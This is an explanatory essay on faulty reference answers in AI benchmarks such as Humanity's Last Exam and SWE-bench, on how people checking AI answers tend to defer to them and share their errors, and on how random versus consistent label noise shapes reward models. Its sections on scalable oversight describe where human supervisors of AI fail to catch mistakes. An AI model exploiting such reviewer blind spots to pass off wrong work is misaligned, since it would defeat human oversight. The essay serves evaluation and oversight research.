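In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. Three draw on existing exercises and exams (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics). Experts wrote the other three from scratch: CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; CritPt, on research-level problems; and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

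Reviewers sorted the apparent errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol into three groups. In a model error, the question is sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the software or AI judge that compares answers marks a correct answer wrong. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is defective.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
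|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | The 98 of 202 that the model failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | The 56 of 100 that it failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | The 74 of 100 that it failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | The 22 of 100 that it failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50, whatever the model answered | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
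| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

In total, the experts attributed 63% of 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 31% to the grader and 6% to the model. Some of the 308 may not be apparent errors, because the last two benchmarks count a flawed question even if the model's answer matched the reference. Excluding those two benchmarks leaves 250 errors, of which the experts attributed 143 (57%) to the benchmark, 95 (38%) to the grader and 12 (5%) to the model.

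Nearly all the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare answers by fixed rules. PHYBench's software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. These are software faults, so they aren't evidence about the experts who wrote the questions.

Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 failed questions, and their verdicts matched on 140 (71%). In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed a benchmark error and the other a grader error, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196 questions, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled each disagreement.

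That 89% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers rarely judged the model wrong. Only 12 model errors remained at the end, so both reviewers can have judged the model wrong on at most 12 questions, while only one did so on 22. Kappa for this judgement lies between about −0.06 and 0.46, depending on how many questions both reviewers marked as model errors. The reviewers often disagreed about which of the model's answers were wrong. Still, even if all 22 conflicts had been resolved against the model, it would have been wrong on at most 34 of the 250 questions (14%).

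After the researchers changed the grader and removed the 86 HLE questions that the reviewers had judged flawed, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score is about 96 correct answers out of 202, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 83%. Deleting questions that the model had failed could therefore explain the whole gain, whether or not those questions were flawed, so the rise is not independent evidence that the reviewers were right.

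### Wrong answers and missing assumptions

A benchmark error can be a wrong reference answer or an ill-posed question. Experts can easily write an ill-posed question, as a CritPt question on the Kitaev honeycomb model shows. In this model, quantum spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb grid and interact with their neighbours. The question sets the strength of every interaction to 1. Solvers must give the number of lowest-energy states, the number of these that belong to a certain class, and their energy to three decimal places.

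The question never writes out the formula for the energy. Some physicists build it from Pauli matrices, σ, and others from spin operators, S, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of them together:

S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4

A physicist who uses Pauli matrices therefore gets an energy four times that of a colleague who uses spin operators. If the first finds −12.000, the second finds −3.000, and neither has made a mistake. They agree on the number of states, because multiplying every energy by four does not change which is lowest. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the formula with Pauli matrices.

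Physicists who had learned different conventions would split between two energies when answering the original question, and their disagreement would look like noise. If they had all learned the Pauli convention, they would all agree and might not notice that anything was missing.

Ansari and colleagues describe one error from each of the six benchmarks, but they do not count wrong answers and missing assumptions separately. Like the Kitaev question, a PRISM-Physics question lacks essential information. It asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed.

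Two other questions have wrong reference answers. In a PHYBench question about spacecraft, the reference formula always works out to zero. In an HLE question about the apparent angles between stars, the author derived the right expression but then made an arithmetic mistake, writing −√2 instead of 2 − √2. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1, so a reader could have caught the error without knowing any physics.

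The remaining two are harder to classify. A question in UGPhysics asks whether a weakly damped particle can return to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one. The reference answer is no, but a weakly damped particle can swing through the resting position sooner. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle only if the particle must not overshoot. The reviewer thought the author might have meant to include "without overshoot" in the question. The CMT-Benchmark question, about a grid of magnetic spins, omits assumptions, and its reference answer leaves out a correct option.

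Six chosen examples cannot show how common wrong reference answers are, but a smaller study of HLE physics gives a rough idea. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles that it does not state. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard. If 16% of all HLE physics questions have wrong reference answers, that would account for a little over a third of the 86 faults that Ansari and colleagues found among 202 questions. Most of the rest would be ambiguities and missing assumptions.

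### Checking all of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE was likely to collect wrong reference answers because of how its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, chose its questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that contributors tested questions on leading models and could submit only those that the models failed, although one model was allowed to succeed on multiple-choice questions. A question with a wrong reference answer passes this test almost automatically. About 13,000 questions passed out of 70,000 attempts. If 5% of the attempts had wrong reference answers and the models failed all of those, 27% of the questions that passed would have wrong reference answers.

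Expert reviewers then checked the questions, but HLE's makers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. GPQA, by contrast, had other experts answer each question. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of HLE's biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

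In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its reference answer and its explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. The experts left a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to believe its wording and answer were both sound. Two separate teams then proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and a final expert chose between the proposals or combined them.

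This left 668 questions unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain. The 73% of HLE questions that were revised or uncertain did not all have wrong answers. The uncertain questions may be good but need rarer expertise or an authoritative source to confirm. Many of the revised questions had a correct answer with a faulty explanation, which does not affect scores because graders look only at the final answer.

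Zhai and colleagues do not report how many questions had faults only in the explanation, but we can estimate the number from their published scores. They compared models on all the text-only questions and on just those whose wording or answer they had revised. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 percentage points on the revised questions and 7.8 points overall. If the overall gain came entirely from the revised questions, they make up 7.8/29.9 = 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. Applying 26% to all of HLE gives the following split.

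| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Question or answer revised | About 650 (estimate) | 26% |
| Only the explanation revised | About 490 (estimate) | 20% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Faulty reference answers were usually wrong rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Wrong answers made up 71% of answer faults in chemistry, 89% in mathematics and 97% in biology and medicine. In one mathematics question, the reference answer was a general formula that failed when the experts checked it on small cases. In physics, the experts more often could not decide. Of the questions that did not pass unchanged, they confirmed only 30% of the problem statements as valid and left most of the others uncertain.

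The revised answers can also be disputed. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects word by word. The task is to say how much of the draft is accepted when both models are the same. The reference answer was slightly less than all of it, because graphics chips round numbers differently during drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly all of it because they took the question to be about the theory. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, so the revision may have replaced one reading of an ambiguous question with another.

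AI models also helped propose repairs, and the experts could see the models' earlier answers. The models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52% on the revised questions. If the experts sometimes adopted an answer that the models shared, part of this gain comes from scoring the models against their own answer.

### Tests that reject working programs

In programming benchmarks, the reference answer is usually a set of tests that a model's code must pass. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects and the tests their maintainers wrote for the original fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently vet each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500.

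OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a program that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For instance, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

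OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed separately in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

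The engineers often chose several labels for one task, and their labels for the type of fault overlapped with the agent pipeline's in 74% of cases. The two differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete programs pass. This was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent pipeline. Such faults raise scores, so an audit that looks only at failed tasks will tend to miss them.

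Models solve some of the tasks that the engineers counted as broken. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro and fail 19.7%, but the engineers counted 24.7% of tasks as broken for reasons other than tests that check too little, so models must have solved some of these, amounting to at least 5% of the benchmark. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, or models may have guessed unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the task didn't mention.

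### When the expert concedes

Some experts have admitted mistakes in their own reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own scripts, got 49 right.

The researchers first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every case. The paper does not give the number of corrected solutions. The researchers also found two questions that left a convention open, and they changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had used.

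When the model and the specialist agree on one of these problems, that is strong evidence that the answer is correct. The answers are long decimals or sequences of numbers that nobody could guess, so two separate mistakes would almost never produce the same one. The main exception is when both relied on the same faulty source, such as a published formula that contains an error.

### Do the audits exaggerate?

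Auditors often start with questions that a model failed, and the fault rate among those is much higher than in the benchmark as a whole. Of the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, 88% were flawed, and these flawed questions make up 43% of all 202. In SWE-bench Verified, 59% of the audited tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500. The lower figures assume that the unreviewed questions have no faults. That is too generous, because a model can pass a flawed question by matching a wrong reference answer or guessing a convention the author didn't state.

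For two physics benchmarks, reviewers examined questions regardless of how the model had answered, so selection cannot explain the faults they found in 38% of CritPt questions and 60% of CMT-Benchmark questions. But many of these faults were mild. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61% on CMT-Benchmark before anyone repaired it. Sound questions could supply at most 40 of those 61 points, so the model must have matched the reference answer on at least a third of its attempts at flawed questions. Reviewers who look for missing assumptions will find some that a specialist, or a model, would fill in correctly. By contrast, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reported defects in about 3% of the questions in its sample of difficult science benchmarks. Its experts probably missed some, because they were checking how models reached their answers and only noticed defects along the way.

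What reviewers see before they decide can also affect their judgments. For the four benchmarks with 250 failed questions, the reviewers were doctoral students who could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review. A persuasive AI review could have swayed both reviewers in the same direction, so their agreement may partly reflect its influence. Reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, and they also found many faults. However, each of those questions had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools.

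The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro were better protected against deferring to the AI. They judged each task from its description, tests and original fix before they saw the AI analysis. They then found more faults than the agent pipeline did, which is hard to explain as deference. But the filter had already flagged every task they reviewed, so they had reason to expect a problem. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of database queries that avoids this. Experts reviewed 73 suspect questions mixed in random order with 80 others, without knowing which were which or seeing any model's answer. They also had to run each reference query, because someone who only reads a query can miss a fault.

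Auditors make mistakes too, and the error rate they report depends on how their verdicts are combined. In reply to FutureHouse, HLE's makers reported a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count an answer as disputed. They say that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Their own audit, which let question writers respond to objections, found 15.4% disagreement across HLE. Question writers might have been able to defend some of the 86 flawed physics questions.

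### Slips, ill-posed questions and blind spots

The mistakes in the *TheoPhysEval* solutions look like slips, since the specialists corrected them once someone pointed them out. The arithmetic error in the question about stars also looks like a slip. A second expert who worked through the same problem would probably catch most mistakes like these. But a reference answer often begins as one person's work, and if nobody else solves the problem, there are no other answers to average out the error. Once it is in the answer key, one author's random error becomes a systematic error in the benchmark, because every model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong.

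Most of the faults in the programming benchmarks make the tasks ill-posed. The SWE-bench Verified audit found flaws in 59% of the tasks it examined, and in 54% the tests required a function name or features that the description didn't mention. The Kitaev question has the same defect. More skilled engineers or physicists could not find the single right answer to such questions, because the missing information is in the author's head or in the original fix. In HLE's mathematics, biology and medicine questions, wrong answers are the bigger problem. These could be slips or gaps in the author's knowledge, and the audits rarely include the author's reaction, which would help distinguish them.

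Either a shared blind spot or independent oversights could explain why the 82 flawed SWE-bench Verified tasks each passed review by three engineers in 2024. Suppose all 1,199 tasks that OpenAI dropped were flawed, and one engineer's objection was enough to drop a task. There would then be 1,281 flawed tasks, the 1,199 dropped plus these 82. If each engineer independently missed 40% of them, all three would miss 6.4%, or about 82.

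The error in the damping question more plausibly reflects a blind spot, since a physicist who remembers critical damping as "the fastest" might well answer no. The reviewer caught this error, but auditors will miss any misconception they share with whoever wrote the reference answer. To measure how common blind spots are, an audit would need to ask many experts each question without showing them the reference answer, and count how many make the same mistake as its author.

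## What happens when people check AI answers they could not produce?

The auditors in the previous section mostly had training in the subjects they checked. Many people who check AI work do not, and could only guess at the answer to a hard question on their own. When they see an AI system's answer, they tend to accept it if it looks plausible, so they share its mistakes rather than making the random errors that guessing would produce.

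Suppose 100 people who know nothing about surgery each answer 100 two-way questions about it by tossing a coin. Each person gets about 50 right, and on any one question roughly half of them are right. If they then see and accept all the answers of an AI system that is right on 75 of the questions, each person's score rises to 75, but everyone is wrong on the same 25. Item accuracy on those 25 questions falls from one half to zero. Their errors have changed from random noise to shared blind spots, although they know no more about surgery than before.

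### An early success with a simpler explanation

Real people do not accept every answer an AI gives them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Some were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Others, from the QuALITY benchmark, were about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story.

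| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66% | 50% |
| Vote of four people with the chatbot | 78% | 86% |

People working with the chatbot scored higher than either they or the chatbot did alone. These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task, who had outscored the chatbot without help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the chatbot.

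On the exam questions, a vote that gave more weight to confident answers removed about a fifth of the errors people made alone, but only about a tenth of those they made with the chatbot. We would expect this if the chatbot had led people into the same mistakes. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the assisted group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, and about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. On the stories, voting helped far more with the chatbot than without it. People could ask for a quotation and look it up in the story, so they could catch a false claim without already knowing the answer. With so few people and questions, some of these differences could be chance.

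In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

This rule can beat both the person and the chatbot without any checking. If participants knew 43 answers out of 100 and guessed among four options on the other 57, they would score 57%, as they did alone. The chatbot was also right 57% of the time when simply asked each question once. Deferring to it on the 57 unknown questions would give

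43 + (0.57 × 57) = 75.5

The actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes the chatbot did equally well on the questions people knew and those they didn't. But the calculation shows that people could have achieved the whole gain without spotting any wrong answers. The gain would disappear once a model could correctly answer every question its users can.

The message counts are weaker evidence, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The rule also cannot explain the results on the stories, where conversation length made no difference. Participants had not read the stories beforehand, so they had little knowledge of their own to use, yet they beat the chatbot by ten points. People can apparently check an AI's answers when they have the source in front of them.

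### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could check answers in fields they did not know. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first said how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. Finally, they searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

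GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking each of its answers. For example, one question asked which of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up both words.

The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). Participants would have scored 75% by copying GPT-4's answers without any research, so the roughly 16 hours each person spent on research did not improve accuracy. The results changed little in a second wave of the experiment, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer and the two groups scored 75% and 74%.

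Poor guidance was part of the problem. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists about the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and the specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right. They also became more confident on average when it was wrong, though by less. Recchia and colleagues attribute this second increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. When participants found nothing that contradicted the answer, they often treated that as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

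Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to trust an answer more. Suppose a search turns up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer should become 82% sure after finding no contradiction, but only 43% sure after finding one. Because the fall is much larger than the rise, average confidence in wrong answers should drop to about 66%, even though confidence rises for most of them.

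Sound reasoning therefore does not easily explain why average confidence in wrong answers rose. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and researching those may have been unusually likely to mislead people. Participants may also have deferred to GPT-4 only gradually, which would explain some of the rise.

### Did the participants make the same mistakes?

The spread of scores suggests that participants without suggestions tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. If each of them had independently had a 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4.

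We can use this to split the error rate of 0.26 into squared bias and variance. The variance is at most about 48 × 0.04² = 0.08, so squared bias makes up at least roughly two-thirds of the error. This assumes that people who do well on some questions do not tend to do worse on others, and that few people ended on exactly 50%, which counted as half right. The group with suggestions had a standard deviation of 6 points, so the limit on its variance is much weaker.

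A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also reports on ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have raised the scores of weaker participants and lowered those of stronger ones. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers did not assign them to this group at random.

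In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 crowdworkers question GPT-3.5 about four problems each, chosen so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 69% after talking to the model, significantly below the model's 75%. Others first read the model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-turn debate, and scored 73%. The opposing arguments helped when the model's own answer was wrong, but overall this group did not beat the model either.

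When the model's own answer was wrong, participants reached the right one in only 72 of 192 conversations (38%). Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, participants did not have to catch an error, because GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation despite having chosen the wrong one beforehand. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies.

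These experiments used lay people, questions with two possible answers, simple methods and models from 2023. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, including fuller forms of debate. Experts might have known where to look, and better guidance might have helped. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch. As the researchers point out, looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong.

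### Ability to judge and readiness to object

A reviewer can miss an error because it looks exactly like sound work, or because the reviewer has some doubt but does not object. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. In this theory, each answer gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Impressions vary, but flawed answers seem worse on average, and the reviewer objects when an impression passes some threshold.

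Let *H* be the share of flawed answers that the reviewer objects to, and *F* the share of sound answers that the reviewer objects to, known as false alarms. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ or *d-prime*, measures how well the reviewer can tell flawed answers from sound ones, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The second, c or the *criterion*, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to object. It is zero for a neutral reviewer and positive for a reluctant one.

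If we count any final answer that differed from the model's as an objection, *H* was 0.38 and *F* was about 0.18 in the preliminary experiment, so d′ and c were both about 0.6. At that d′, with one answer in four wrong, the best possible threshold would have given an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 75% for accepting everything, and would have caught about 6% of the model's errors. A supervisor who can barely tell good answers from bad, and who wants to be right as often as possible, should defer almost every time, but is then of almost no use for finding errors.

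The catch rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Without the false-alarm rate, we can't say whether the physicians failed to see the errors or were reluctant to object. A high catch rate can also mislead, since a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting false alarms as well as catches.

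In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who read AI-written explanations accepted an AI's answers more often and caught fewer of its errors. Their overall accuracy did not fall, presumably because they also accepted more of its correct answers.

### What experts missed

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both rates for experts reviewing an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, dropping any that a viewer could not have verified from the video.

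The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's sound scores. This gives

d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

The experts could therefore tell good scores from bad ones moderately well, but they were reluctant to object. The table shows what the theory predicts for experts with the same ability but a different threshold for objecting.

| Threshold | Planted errors caught | Sound scores challenged |
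|---|---|---|
| The experts' own (c = 0.72) | 44% | 10% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 71% | 29% |
| Low enough to catch nine errors in ten | 90% | 56% |

A neutral threshold would have cut the share of missed errors from 56% to 29%, so the experts' reluctance to flag errors accounts for about half of the misses. But it would also have raised an average expert's total mistakes from about 23 to about 30 out of 106 judgments (26 planted errors and 80 sound scores). The experts' reluctance was reasonable if a missed error is no worse than a false alarm. In safety work, a missed error may be far worse, which would justify a lower threshold.

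Experts' shared reluctance to challenge scores can look like a blind spot when their judgments are combined by majority vote. If each of the 12 experts independently had a 44% chance of challenging each planted error, a majority would challenge only 24% of the errors. A developer who instead flagged every score challenged by at least four experts would catch 85% of the errors and flag only 3% of the sound scores. A lower threshold could therefore catch many of the errors that a majority vote misses. The real figures would probably be less favourable, because some errors were harder to see than others. Experts caught 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

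Lowering the threshold does not help when nobody notices the error. One video, on meiosis, placed DNA replication in prophase I, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

The study has other limits. One researcher settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and the experts' initial scores agreed only moderately (an alpha of 0.38). Some objections the study counted as false alarms may therefore have been defensible opinions about teaching.

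### People who already have an answer

The experts in *EduPanel* rarely adopted the planted errors, even those they had failed to challenge. They revised 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards it, or about 11 of 312 scores. They had already watched the video and formed a view, unlike someone guessing about surgery.

People who have already formed their own view can even be too ready to reject an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People stuck to their initial judgement 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, and 66% of the time when the AI was right to contradict it. In these disagreements, people were poor at telling good advice from bad (d′ was about 0.4),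 as in the preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, but here they leaned towards rejecting it (c was about −0.6).

Giving an opinion first does not protect people from an AI's mistakes if they know too little to have an informed one. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment also gave their own probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, and they still shifted towards its mistakes.

Not every error that people share with an AI comes from deference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), people answered questions without seeing GPT-5-mini's answers. Their majority answer was right on roughly 60% of the questions the model got right, but on only about 29% of those it got wrong. Difficulty alone could explain this gap, because people and the model may have given different wrong answers.

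Berger and colleagues' data are more telling because they show how often people choose the same wrong answer as the AI without having seen it. The researchers examined cases in which the AI was wrong and one unaided person was right, then drew a second unaided person to break the tie. The second person chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. On cases like these, hiding the AI's answer from reviewers would not be enough to stop them from repeating its mistakes.

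## What does a model learn from random errors, and what from consistent ones?

With enough data, a model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than any of its labelers if their errors are random, because random errors contain no pattern to copy. If the errors are consistent, the model will tend to learn them as it gets better at predicting labels.

### Why random flips do limited harm

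Suppose labelers comparing two answers favour the better one with probability *q*, and random mistakes then flip a share *e* of the labels. A label can end up favouring the better answer in two ways. Either the labeler favoured it and no flip occurred, or the labeler favoured the worse answer and a flip happened to correct the label. The observed rate is therefore

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

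For *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, this gives 0.74. The preference looks weaker, but it is still for the same answer. Subtracting one half from the observed rate shows why:

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*q* − ½)

Flips shrink the margin, but they cannot reverse it while *e* is below one half.

Random flips shrink the margin between two answers, so detecting it takes more labels. A margin half as large takes about four times as many. On close comparisons, a flip rate of *e* therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

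More data does not help when labelers consistently favour the worse answer. If *q*, the rate at which they choose the better answer, is 0.3, random flips at a rate of 20% raise the observed rate to 0.38, which is still below one half. Each new batch of labels therefore strengthens the model's preference for the worse answer.

The formula unrealistically assumes that flips are equally common on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uneven noise does not reverse any preference as long as *e* stays below one half on each pair, but the hardest pairs will need the most labels.

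Randomly flipping labels also weakens a reward model's preference for one answer over another. The standard Bradley–Terry model converts a preference rate *p* into a reward gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rate of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.20 and a rate of 0.74 gives 1.05, so flipping a fifth of the labels roughly halves the gap without changing which answer ranks higher. Wu found a similar effect when training reward models on randomly swapped labels. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average reward gap halved at a swap rate of about 16% for one model and 33% for a larger one.

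Random noise can leave a model with a consistent bias. When Wu swapped half the labels, which removed all the information in them, the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between reward and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. The noise could not have taught the model to prefer long answers, so it more likely removed the evidence that would have overridden a tendency the model already had.

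### Image classifiers and a forum dispute

Neural networks can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. Only about 11% of the labels were right, but the best network still recognised 91% of new digits, because the right label remained slightly more common than any single wrong one.

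*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows if errors are spread evenly over the wrong options and the error rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of options. The limit is 50% for two options and 90% for ten digits, so the 89% error rate in the digit experiment was just below the limit.

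Getting near the limit takes a lot of data. With ten random labels per correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 labels in all. With fifty random labels per correct one, they needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all. In their tests, errors that favoured particular wrong digits made little difference until the most common wrong digit was about as common as the right one.

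Networks can learn from data with twenty wrong labels for each right one, and people on AI safety forums have argued about whether this is reassuring. Optimists doubt that biased human ratings would do more than slightly reduce a model's performance. Others reply that people's errors are regular and predictable, so a model that learns to predict ratings will learn the errors too. The optimists answer that a chatbot gets most of its abilities from reading text, and that human feedback adjusts it only slightly afterwards.

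The digit experiment cannot settle this dispute because it included no shared blind spots. The added errors depended at most on which digit an image showed, not on the particular image, so the right label was the most likely one for every image. A blind spot would be a 4 that most people read as a 9, and collecting more labels for that image would mostly add more 9s.

### Random and consistent errors at the same rate

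*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a small language model on preference data after flipping labels either at random or according to answer length, then measured how often the model ranked pairs correctly. At a flip rate of 40%, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, scored 57.0% with random flips and 52.0% with length-dependent ones. Dr.DPO, a variant meant to resist noise, scored 58.8% with random flips and 44.9% with length-dependent ones, which is worse than guessing. At a flip rate of 10%, DPO scored 62.3% with random flips and 51.7% with length-dependent ones. But the two other methods lost little at that rate, so the size of DPO's gap may be a quirk of one training run.

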